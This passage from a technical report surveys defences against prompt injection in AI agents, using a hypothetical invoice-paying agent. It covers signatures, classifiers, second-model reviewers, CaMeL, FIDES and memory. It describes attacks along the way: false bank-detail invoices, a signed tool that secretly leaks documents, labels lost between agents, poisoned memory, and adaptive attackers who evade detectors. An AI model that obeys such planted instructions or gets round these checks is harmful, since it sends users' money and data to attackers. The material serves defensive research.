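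Anthropic introduced the check to prevent distillation, in which someone extracts Claude's reasoning to train another model. Any protection against a tampered history is a side effect, and it is incomplete. Anthropic's developer documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, tells developers who remove injected text from a conversation to delete every later thinking block too. An attacker with write access could presumably do the same after changing an old message, leaving the API with nothing to compare. This could work between user requests, but not during a series of tool calls, when the API requires the blocks. The attacker could also add a false message at the end, since adding to a conversation is always allowed. A false supplier note that the host loads at the start of a new conversation also passes, because the check covers only later changes.

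OpenAI also returns encrypted reasoning by default to developers who keep their own history, but its guide doesn't describe any check on the surrounding messages. Developers can instead leave the conversation on OpenAI's servers and refer to it by an identifier, so that an intruder who can write to their own disk can't edit the history. OpenAI's *websocket events* reference mentions encrypted reasoning as an option for companies that don't want OpenAI to store their data.

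History stored on a server still needs rules about who may add to it. Lotfi and colleagues note that Agent2Agent, a protocol agents use to delegate tasks to each other, keeps shared history under an identifier but doesn't specify an owner. Any authenticated client that learns the identifier can therefore read the history or poison later tasks.

### Replay and old versions

A signature stays valid when someone resends the signed data, so the clerk's request includes a nonce and an expiry time to prevent reuse. The host rejects any nonce it has already accepted, and it can forget a nonce once the request has expired. Sambrook and Sovio use a counter in each session, which also limits how many signatures the agent can request.

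If version 2 of a tool fixes a dangerous flaw, version 1 still has a valid signature, and an attacker could offer it again. The code that Bhatt and colleagues publish for ETDI logs a warning in this case and leaves the decision to the client's policy. If that policy is only to warn, the client then stores the old version as the approved one. Software distributors handle this better by naming the current release in separate metadata, so a valid signature is no longer enough for an old release to be accepted. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) assumes this method in its work on tools.

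Freshness checks are easy to leave for later. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes a production system that requires signed clearance for each tool server, but leaves freshness and revocation of those clearances to future work. Logs also need freshness checks, because an attacker could restore last week's supplier log along with its validly signed last hash. If the signed value includes an entry count, and each of the agent's 400 daily payments adds an entry, a log from five working days ago will be 2,000 entries short.

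### Text that looks the same

A hash is computed from bytes, and the same content can be stored as different bytes. Unicode has two ways to encode the é in "café", and two programs may write the fields of a JSON file in different orders. Prompt caching, in which a provider reuses its work on the start of a prompt, also requires an exact byte match, and Anthropic's *Cache diagnostics* warns that a reordered tool or a timestamp in the system prompt is enough to break it. In an integrity check, such differences cause false alarms, and staff who see many will learn to ignore them. The usual remedy is to hash a canonical format, which permits only one way to write each piece of data.

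The opposite mistake, letting one signature fit two different payments, is more dangerous. If a program joins the invoice number and the amount without a separator before signing them, invoice 12 for £3,450 and invoice 123 for £450 both become 123450 and have the same signature. A JSON file that lists the account number twice can cause similar trouble if the checking program reads the first number and the bank reads the second. The host should reject such files. When it accepts a file, it should pay using the values it read during the check.

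### Where the signing key lives

Anyone who can use the signing key can make false data pass verification. Sambrook and Sovio cite OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework that lost private keys to a single injected email in under five minutes. A hardware keystore prevents such theft because the chip does the signing itself and never releases the key. But the chip can't distinguish a request that reflects the user's wishes from one that an attacker planted in an email, so a hijacked agent can misuse the key without copying it.

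The agent should not be able to use the keys that sign its own context. The clerk's key belongs on the clerk's device, ideally one that displays the request before signing it. The key for the supplier log belongs with a separate service that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. The list of trusted public keys also needs protection, since an attacker who can add a key to it can sign as anyone.

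### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that the data came from someone with the key and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the data is true or harmless.

Aun and colleagues demonstrated that a tool with a valid signature can still leak data. Their signed tool reads text from scanned documents as expected, but a hidden routine keeps documents from earlier calls. In their example, an agent processes a salary sheet and later sends an invoice to an approved text-recognition service, and the routine adds the salary sheet to that request. The signature check passes because the signature covers the whole tool, including the hidden routine.

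They then ran the tool under MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that limits where a tool can send data. Its stronger configurations blocked an attempt to send data directly to an unlisted address, but the hidden leak succeeded in all three trials under each of the seven configurations. Three trials are few, but more would probably give the same result because the defence checks the destination, which was approved. The researchers' solution is to run each call in a fresh copy of the tool that holds only the data that the call's destination is allowed to receive. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs.

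Email has the same limit. Mail servers often sign outgoing messages on behalf of their domain, so the host can often check that an email came from Norland's domain. But a false change of bank details sent from a hacked Norland mailbox will pass that check, and so will a message in which an honest employee forwards text containing a hidden instruction.

Most of the web has no such signatures. An encrypted connection proves which site delivered a page, but it doesn't show who wrote the reviews or comments on it. A host that rejected all unsigned text could not read an invoice from most new suppliers, so hosts have to let unsigned text in and label it with where it came from.

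## Detecting manipulation with classifiers and second models

When an invoice from a new supplier has no signature to check, the host can only judge it by its content. A detector can judge any text this way, signed or not, but it will miss some attacks and flag some legitimate invoices. An attacker can also keep rewording an email until one version gets through.

### Screening and marking the text

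An input classifier scores how likely a piece of text, such as an email, is to contain an injected instruction. If the score exceeds a threshold, the host blocks the text or adds a warning. Many classifiers are small language models trained on ordinary text and known attacks. Their small size makes them inexpensive to run. A developer can also prompt a large general-purpose model to make the same judgment, but this requires an extra model call for each check.

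A classifier usually receives the text without the user's task. A request to update bank details is normal in a supplier's email, so a classifier can easily miss a false one, just as Copilot's classifier missed the EchoLeak email.

Marking untrusted text as data, as Patlan and colleagues did with replies from X, relies on the agent's own model to judge the text. It adds only a few tokens. Because it doesn't classify the text, it raises no false alarms, but it also gives no warning when it fails. In a related method, the host repeats the user's request after the retrieved text.

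### Running the task again without the request

A hijacked agent's next action depends more on the attacker's text than on the user's request. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, turn this into a test:

1. The agent reads the email and outputs its tool calls as usual, and the host holds them.
2. The host runs the model again on the same tool results, but replaces the clerk's request with a neutral one: "Summarize the provided content. If there are any instructions, execute them."
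3. The host saves any tool calls from this second run. It keeps them for later steps too, because the second run has no real task to do and may reach the injected action sooner.
4. The host converts each call into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If a held call is similar enough to a saved one, the host stops the agent.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the supplier list, both runs output the forwarding call and the host catches it. If the email is harmless, the second run should produce only a summary. The method roughly doubles the number of model calls, but the two runs can happen at the same time, so they add little delay.

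Zhu and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o and four fixed styles of attack.

| Defence | False alarms | Clean tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80.41% | 16.06% |
| Markers around retrieved text | – | 82.47% | 13.39% |
| User's request repeated | – | 83.51% | 9.18% |
| Small classifier (DeBERTa) | 61.86% | 38.14% | 2.58% |
| GPT-4o as detector | 0% | 81.44% | 1.27% |
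| MELON | 9.28% | 68.04% | 0.24% |

GPT-4o looks like the best detector for its price, but it missed at least a fifth of the injections. The agent ignored most of those, so few succeeded. Both text detectors also stopped the whole task whenever they flagged something, even if the agent would have ignored the injection. Under attack, the agent finished only about 21% of its tasks with either detector, compared with 59% with MELON. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a company could therefore halt its invoice agent by sending it suspicious emails.

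MELON's nine false alarms all came from tasks in which the user told the agent to follow instructions from elsewhere, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these are real risks and shouldn't count as errors. But such alarms would still be a problem for the finance department, whose agent handles this kind of task all day. A genuine invoice contains a request for payment, so the second run would probably output the same payment call as the first, and MELON would block the payment.

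Zhu and colleagues also propose averaging many masked runs, each with a different neutral prompt. If harmless actions have an average similarity of μ and the alarm threshold is θ, then averaging n runs gives a false alarm with probability at most exp(−2n(θ − μ)²). For μ = 0.3, θ = 0.5 and n = 100, that is e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000. But the formula assumes the runs make independent errors, which is doubtful when the same model processes the same email in all 100. Also, few companies would pay for 100 extra runs at every step.

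### Asking whether an action fits the request

A second model can instead review what the agent is about to do. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a separate model reads the conversation before each action and "decides whether the action matches what you asked for", according to documentation quoted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). Another layer inspects tool results and adds warnings to suspicious ones (InfoQ, 2026).

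The blog gu-log (2026) reports Anthropic's measurements of a two-stage review. On 10,000 real tool calls, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, and adding the second cut this to 0.4%. The second stage also cleared some actions that the first had rightly flagged, so misses rose from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions.

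Ambiguous requests are harder to judge. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of such requests, in which auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that went beyond the user's permission and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. Manual approval may be no better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode led to fewer harmful actions than asking the user each time, based on real sessions from May and June 2026 that a model graded for harm.

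Designers also have to choose what the reviewing model reads. If it reads the invoice behind a payment, an attacker can write text in the invoice aimed at the reviewer as well as the agent. If it doesn't, it can't check whether the account number in the payment came from the right source.

### SIEVE: fixed rules first, a model for the rest

Most actions are easy to judge, so sending all of them to a second model wastes time. *SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that settles simple cases with fixed rules.

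Before the agent reads anything from outside, a model turns the user's request and the list of tools into a graph of expected calls. For each value in a call, the graph records where it should come from: the request itself, a named field in an earlier result, or somewhere unspecified in an earlier result. When the agent proposes a call, ordinary code compares it with the graph. If the call matches exactly one expected step and every value is right, the host runs it without consulting another model. All other calls go to a second layer, which calculates a score:

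S = 0.1 × relevance + 0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × source reliability + 0.1 × (1 − risk)

Each part lies between 0 and 1. A model supplies only the necessity score, by judging whether the user's task needs the action. The host approves the action if S is at least 0.8, blocks it if S is 0.5 or less, and otherwise asks the user.

These weights give risk little influence. A money transfer has the maximum risk, 1.0, but that lowers its score by only 0.1. Suppose the model rates a false payment as fully necessary, with a relevance of 0.9 and a source reliability of 0.5. The score is 0.09 + 0.70 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.84, and the payment goes through without anyone's approval. The fixed rules could let the same payment through even sooner. If the graph expects the account number to come from the invoice's account field, a number from that field on a false invoice passes.

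Still, SIEVE did well on AgentLure, a set of tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent finds along the way. It cut the success rate of AgentLure's 320 attacks from 33.1% to 5.94%, and the agent completed 97.5% of clean tasks. A stricter defence that held the agent to a plan made in advance let through 2.81% of attacks, but the agent completed 42.5% of clean tasks. On AgentDojo, SIEVE cut the attack success rate from 11.99% to 0.34%, while the share of clean tasks completed fell from 89.69% to 87.63%. MELON stopped slightly more attacks on AgentDojo, but the agent using it completed only 72.16% of clean tasks.

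SIEVE also made 43% fewer second-layer calls than a version that sent every action to the second layer. This cut the average time per task from 2.74 to 2.07 seconds, with no loss in completed tasks.

Liang and colleagues found that all 19 successful AgentLure attacks had the same cause. The user had told the agent to follow an outside source, such as a calendar event, and the attacker had replaced the source's content. Nothing in the agent's context showed what the original had been. An email falsely claiming that Norland has changed its bank details poses the same problem. The agent could not tell whether the change was real by rereading the email, but a call to Norland on a known phone number would confirm it or rule it out.

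### When attackers adapt

Liang and colleagues also used a model with access to SIEVE's scoring rules to rewrite each attack once, which raised the attack success rate on AgentLure from 5.94% to 7.5%. A real attacker may rewrite an attack many more times.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, including marking, classifiers and MELON, against attackers who kept adapting to each one. Some targeted prompt injection, and others targeted jailbreaks, in which users try to get around a model's own safety rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The original tests had relied largely on fixed lists of known attacks or on weak automated attacks, so they provided little evidence of how the defences would perform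 against new ones.

These attackers had plenty of computing power and, in the classifier tests, saw the detector's score after every attempt. Someone who emails a false invoice to a company gets much less feedback, unless they can practise on a copy of the same product. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

### Attack rates on newer models

The security company Gray Swan ran a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% per attempt on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the lowest rate offers little reassurance if an attacker can easily try many times. If each email had a 0.5% chance of success, at least one of 100 independent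 emails would succeed with probability 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%.

Some newer models resist known attacks much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results on 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan collected from its contests. Without safeguards specific to prompt injection, the success rate was 0.1% after one attempt and 1.0% after 15. Among other developers' models, the lowest rate after 15 attempts was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. According to The Decoder, the system card for Claude Opus 5 reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. But the contestants were targeting other models, so the 1.0% doesn't show how well Fable 5.1 would resist an attacker who targets it specifically.

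*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) tested that kind of attacker on other models, giving AI attackers up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. The strongest attacker succeeded in 34% of scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model in the study, and in 90% to 99% against the six others. Weaker attackers almost never beat Argon within 150 attempts, so a model that looks safe against today's attackers may be vulnerable to better ones.

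These results are for models without outer defences. The injected tasks were also harmless, such as logging someone's blood pressure, and a model might resist a harmful request more strongly. In a smaller test with Google's outer defences on, a weaker attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios, with 25 attempts at each.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 99% of hostile inputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among a million inputs, 100 are hostile and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless inputs. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1 in 100.

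If the invoice agent reads one email for each of its 400 daily payments, it gets about four false alarms a day and one hostile email every 25 working days. By the time a real alarm appears, the clerk has dismissed about 100 false ones and may well dismiss this one too. Catching every attack would hardly help, because it would add only one real alarm per million inputs. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would help more, since about 1 alarm in 11 would then be real.

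The company can also narrow what it checks, for example by running the same detector only on emails that ask for a change of bank details. If 1 in 50 of those emails is hostile, about two in three alarms would be correct.

### What a detector should decide

Detection takes few resources and works on unsigned text, which makes up most of what an agent receives. It can also force attackers to make more attempts. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser against an adaptive attacker, improved safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%. If attempts were independent, the attacker would need about 71 on average instead of about 12, and each extra attempt would give someone another chance to notice. An earlier version of the safeguards had only reduced the rate to 7.6%, so their quality matters a great deal.

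For a payment, though, one missed attack may be enough to lose the money permanently. An attacker can choose the wording and try again, and the most convincing false invoice may contain nothing suspicious. The company should therefore let a detector hold a payment but never approve one. A payment to a new account should still have to pass rules that the host enforces regardless of any model's output.

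## Tracking where data came from and limiting what it may influence

A host can enforce a payment rule without evaluating any text if it tracks where each value in the payment came from. It can do this with information-flow control, a technique from ordinary computer security. The host attaches a provenance label to every piece of data, recording its source and how far the company trusts that source. Neither the model nor anything written in an invoice can change the label. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy and allows or blocks the call.

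### How labels combine

The simplest scheme has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). A value computed from several inputs takes the label of its least trusted input. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) writes this as a join: T ⊔ T = T, but T ⊔ U = U. If the host adds together a price from a purchase order and a delivery charge from an untrusted email, the total is untrusted.

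A second set of labels can record who may read each piece of data. Only people allowed to read every input may then read the result. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an assistant reads an email from Priya to Alex with confidential sales figures, and another from Marco to Alex. A reply based on both has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the host won't send it to Marco without a person's review. The rule prevents this leak, which involves no attack on the assistant.

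### Norland's invoice under the rule

The finance department could set a separate rule for each argument of the payment tool. Suppose a false invoice is for £4,180, the amount on a genuine purchase order, but lists an account ending 7302.

| Argument | Permitted source | Value the agent proposes | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | An email, if a purchase order matches | £4,180, from the email | Allow |
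| Account number | The verified supplier register only | Ending 7302, from the email | Block |
| Payment reference | Any | Invoice number, from the email | Allow |

The host blocks the payment because of one argument in the tool call, however convincing the email is. Copying the number into a note first doesn't help the attacker, as long as the host stores the number's label with the note.

Paying the real Norland is more complicated than the table suggests, because the host has to look up Norland's account in the register using a name from the email. Under Costa and colleagues' rule, a tool's result inherits the labels of its arguments, so even the correct account number would be labeled untrusted. The company needs an exception that treats any account number from the register as trusted. This is fairly safe, because an attacker who controls the name can only choose among accounts the company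 has already verified. The attacker could still direct money to the wrong supplier, so the purchase order has to match the supplier as well as the amount.

### Why a model's output is hard to label

In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow a value from one memory location to the next. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that this doesn't work for language models because a model may paraphrase or summarise a text, and the text may influence a later action even if none of its words are copied. The safe assumption is that everything a model outputs depends on everything it has read.

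That assumption severely limits the invoice agent, because once the model has read one email, every payment it proposes is untrusted, even a correct one. Two systems, CaMeL and FIDES, avoid this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

### CaMeL: a plan fixed before the agent reads anything

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It divides the work between two models, an idea that Simon Willison had proposed in 2023. An invoice agent built this way would work as follows:

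1. A privileged model reads the clerk's request and the tool descriptions, but nothing from outside. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it in a variable that the privileged model never sees.
3. When the program needs a fact from the email, the interpreter asks a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
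4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. *CaMeLoT* (2026) calls these labels capabilities, as CaMeL's designers do.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a function that examines the call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".

The privileged model's program might look like this:

```
email   = next_unread_email()
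invoice = ask_quarantined_model("Extract supplier and amount", email)
order   = find_purchase_order(invoice.supplier, invoice.amount)
account = look_up_register(invoice.supplier)
if order:
    pay(account, invoice.amount)
```

If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the supplier list, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't send email. The email can affect whether the program reaches the payment step, but it can't add a forwarding step.

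A fixed plan doesn't protect the values that pass through it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes an example from the CaMeL paper. A user asks an agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can write to the notes may get the quarantined model to return a different address. The agent then follows the plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker. Willison's 2023 design had this flaw. CaMeL's labels fix it by recording that the address came from the notes, so the interpreter can block the email or ask the user first.

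### What the plan and the policies each contribute

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL with its policies off and then on, using the models GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5 on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With the policies off, 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded, compared with none of 588 with them on. But the policies cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 66.7% to 37.5% on GPT-5.2, and from 70.8% to 37.5% on MiMo-v2.5.

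The fixed plan therefore stopped nearly all of these attacks by itself. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. A payment agent needs the policies more than these averages suggest, because its plan already contains the call the attacker wants.

Agents complete fewer tasks when they have to plan without seeing the data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents. CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points on the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures happened because the agent learned partway through that it needed a step the plan didn't include. An invoice agent would fail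 in the same way if a supplier sent a credit note and the program had no branch for one. The researchers also had to document the exact format of every tool's results, because the privileged model writes code to read those results before it has seen any.

### Losing labels between agents

CaMeL can fail when one agent passes work to another, even if each agent follows CaMeL's rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of three CaMeL agents to summarize job applicants and send the summary over Slack. In the applicant database, they had hidden an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent treated the database text as untrusted but pasted it into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it planned and sent the extra email.

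Their solution, multi-CaMeL, uses one channel for instructions and another for data. The interpreter stops an agent from putting tool results into the instructions, and labels stay attached to the data. The researchers tested it on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL applied to each agent separately, and never with multi-CaMeL.

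The 12.9% is an average over models with very different results. 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. Attacks that aren't in the benchmark might still succeed against GPT-5.5. CaMeL's advantage is that an injection can't add a step to the plan, however it is worded, provided the software tracks labels correctly.

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter updates a variable's label only when the program assigns it a value. Suppose a program skips an assignment because an account balance is high. The variable keeps its old value and its "public" label, even though that value now reveals something about the balance. They also found that inserting untrusted values into a string could make CaMeL treat them as trusted. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing Python with a simpler language designed for security.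 Garby and colleagues built such a language and used the proof-checking system Lean to verify its label rules.

### FIDES: choosing each step while the data stays hidden

FIDES, developed by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses one step at a time. When a tool returns data that is less trusted than the current context, the host stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. The model can also open the variable, but the model's context then takes on the variable's label.

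The host can restrict the quarantined model's answers to a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer to "Does this email contain an invoice?" carries one bit of information, so a policy may accept it even though the email is untrusted. The attacker can make the answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into it. This lets FIDES choose its next step based on an email, whereas a CaMeL program must already contain every branch it might need.

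Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without these restricted answers. They also applied the same rules to an ordinary agent that reads everything directly.

| AgentDojo tasks completed | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
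| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |

Without rules, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent. The researchers counted no successful attacks against either agent when rules were in place. AgentDojo's automatic scoring did record 3 successes against FIDES, but the researchers checked them by hand and concluded that no real injection had succeeded.

FIDES did worse on travel because many of the travel tools were allowed to run in an untrusted context, so hiding data in variables brought little benefit, and because GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, travel completion rose from 41% to 68%. Both models are old now, and a current one would probably handle the variables better, but it wouldn't help where the policy forbids the task.

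In May 2026 Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the framework can either hide untrusted text from the main model or let the model read it and then restrict what the agent does. With the second option, one untrusted item makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes it.

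### When the rules forbid the task

Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example by scheduling a payment. Reading the file made the context untrusted, so the host blocked the payment, as it was designed to. Accounts-payable agents routinely face this problem.

More precise rules can recover some of these tasks. In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to a manager. The page has to influence the body of the email but should never affect who receives it. A rule that applies to the whole tool call must either block the email or leave the recipient unprotected. Their system, PACT, assigns each argument a role, such as "target" for recipients and accounts or "content" for message text, and sets a minimum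 level of trust for that role. On AgentDojo, with the three strongest of five models, PACT stopped every attack and completed 38.1% to 46.4% of tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL at the same level of security.

CaMeL and FIDES can both check the arguments of a tool call separately, so they can require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message. Fan and colleagues go too far in describing both designs as checking only whole calls. However, the rules in the main FIDES test did not check arguments separately, so its results probably understate what more precise rules could achieve.

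Another option is endorsement, an explicit decision to accept an untrusted value for a specific purpose. Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, can write endorsements into its program before it reads any outside data. With its checks always on, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks on GPT-5.2. Turning endorsement off lowered completion from 75% to 62.5% on Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% on MiMo-v2.5.

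Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attack runs against Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the agent would have blocked the false payment, but also an honest one. The CaMeL paper reports the same case in its evaluation and places it outside the attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop.

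Endorsing an account number in an email would remove the protection the invoice agent most needs, while endorsing the result of a register lookup would keep most of it. A person can also approve exceptions one at a time, although Willison quotes a warning from CaMeL's designers about "user fatigue", in which people who are asked too often approve everything.

Microsoft's researchers also propose other ways to reduce unnecessary blocks. A tool could label each field of its result separately, so that a sender's address doesn't take on the label of the email's body. The agent could also see the labels and policies, so that it can plan its work to avoid a block. Microsoft is considering whether some labels should stop applying later in a run, but that would be risky if the untrusted text had already influenced the model.

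### Context-to-execution integrity: authority for the whole action

A payment can have an acceptable amount and the correct account number and still be one that nobody should make. A second payment of £4,180 to the real Norland is an example. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, proposes a system that checks three things before a tool runs:

- **The fields.** Each protected argument must come from a trusted source or through a "typed release", in which trusted code checks an untrusted value and approves it for one argument only. An approved file path can fill the path argument but can't choose the tool. The word "approved" in an email never counts as an approval.
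- **The effect.** For arguments such as code or database commands, trusted code works out exactly what the tool would change and authorises that change.
- **The call itself.** The host must hold an unused permission for this action, which it uses up when the tool runs.

The host ties all three to a digest of the complete action, so changing any part of it afterwards invalidates the authorisation. If the finance department issued one permission per purchase order, there would be no permission left for a repeated invoice.

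Untrusted text can still go into a comment or report as quoted evidence. If another agent later reads that comment, the text counts as untrusted again.

Santos-Grueiro tested four open-weight models, including Qwen3.6-27B and gpt-oss-120b, and archived output from four hosted models. On a benchmark of 400 coding tasks, the system completed 231 (58%) safely and let no unauthorised action through. In 73 of the failures the model's output was malformed, in 61 the effect lacked authorisation, and in 35 the authorised action ran but didn't complete the task. Another 720 runs on AgentDojo produced 199 safe completions (28%) and no unauthorised actions among the protected calls. Those runs covered six defence settings, so 28% isn't the full system's completion rate.

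The zeros are counts of violations of the written policy. If the policy wrongly listed emails as a trusted source of account numbers, a payment stolen by emailing a false account number would not be counted.

### Writing and maintaining the policies

Someone has to decide which arguments need protection and which sources to trust. Santos-Grueiro's policies cover 24 tools with 149 fields, and the code that checks values needed 141 tests. A first audit found 18 problems, half of them severe. The problems included rules that accepted approvals written in ordinary language, and harmful fields that the policy treated as ordinary data.

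Adding a tool server to Microsoft's prototype requires, for each tool, a description of its output format, a function that passes labels from inputs to results, and a policy. In the Agent Framework, a tool that the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public, so one omission can undo the protection. Microsoft has asked developers whether to make "untrusted" the default.

Labels can also be too broad. The version of GitHub's tool server that supports them marks everything in a private repository as trusted. If an employee copied a customer's bug report into a private repository, any instruction hidden in the report would be marked as trusted.

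Software can help write these rules, but it makes mistakes. When Fan and colleagues used it to draft rules for 20 real tools, it identified the roles of arguments with 87.1% accuracy and the sources of values with 77.4% accuracy. To limit the damage from such mistakes, PACT applies the stricter label when the correct one is uncertain, which blocks more legitimate work. Microsoft suggests deriving some rules from descriptions that tools already provide, for example by treating results from any tool that reaches the open internet as untrusted.

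An invoice agent has few tools, and only one of them moves money, so the company using it can write the payment rules by hand and test them thoroughly. That would be much harder for a general assistant whose users keep adding tools from strangers.

### Intent-to-execution integrity and biased judgement

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, ask what would have to be true for an agent's actions to reflect its user's intent. They propose four conditions, three of which concern the data an agent reads:

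- **Instruction integrity:** every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user, who may choose to delegate some decisions to outside content.
- **Data-flow integrity:** values reach only the tools and recipients that their origins permit.
- **Judgement integrity:** irrelevant or manipulative content doesn't change the agent's decisions.

The fourth condition, tool integrity, requires each tool to do only what it declares. The email tool postmark-mcp broke it by secretly copying outgoing messages.

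This position paper has no benchmark of its own, but it rates existing defences against the four conditions. It rates CaMeL as fully enforcing instruction and data-flow integrity but neither of the other two conditions. Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's label tracking, so the full ratings describe its design more accurately than its software.

Judgement integrity is the hardest condition to enforce. Let J(q, d) be the agent's decision on a request q after it reads data d, and let δ be an addition that doesn't change the right answer. The condition is then

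J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

for every such δ. Suppose a courier's invoice is £60 above the purchase order, and the courier adds a false note that a fuel surcharge is normal under the contract. The right answer is still to query the invoice, but the note persuades the model to accept the difference. The money goes to a verified account, and the amount comes from a source that the policy permits. No flow rule has stopped the payment, because the agent was supposed to read the invoice and form a view of it.

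Qu and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that earlier work already defines agent security. They reply that this work usually assumes trustworthy tools and covers only how an agent chooses its tool calls and arguments, so it misses malicious tools and biased judgement. The second is that judgement integrity is too vague, and they reply that naming it exposes a gap that defences overlook. The third is that the four conditions together are too strong for real systems. They reply that software engineers also define correctness for whole programs that they can't yet verify. These replies are reasonable, but the equation still has problems. Even an agent that approved every invoice would satisfy it. Testing it also requires someone who already knows the right answer, because otherwise nobody can tell which additions are irrelevant.

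A company can avoid some of this difficulty by having code make the decision instead of the model. If the host rejects any invoice more than £10 above its purchase order, the courier's note has no effect on the payment. That works for amounts, which code can compare, but not for a request to recommend the best courier.

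## Protecting stored memory and summaries

A provenance label protects a payment only while it stays attached to the account number, and an agent can lose the label when it saves the number to memory. Memory systems often use a model to pick out what seems useful in a stranger's email, rewrite it and later merge it with other notes, instead of keeping the email as it arrived.

### How a stranger's claim becomes the agent's own knowledge

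Suppose someone emails the invoice agent that Norland "has changed banks" and gives an account ending 7302.

1. On Monday the agent reads the email and saves a note: "Norland's new account ends 7302." The host records the agent as the author.
2. On Friday the memory system merges the note with Norland's other records. The resulting profile lists 7302 as Norland's account and doesn't mention the email.
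3. A month later Norland sends a genuine invoice. The agent looks up the profile and proposes a payment to 7302.

Integrity checks don't help here, because the agent wrote the profile itself and nobody has altered it since. A detector would classify it as an ordinary supplier record.

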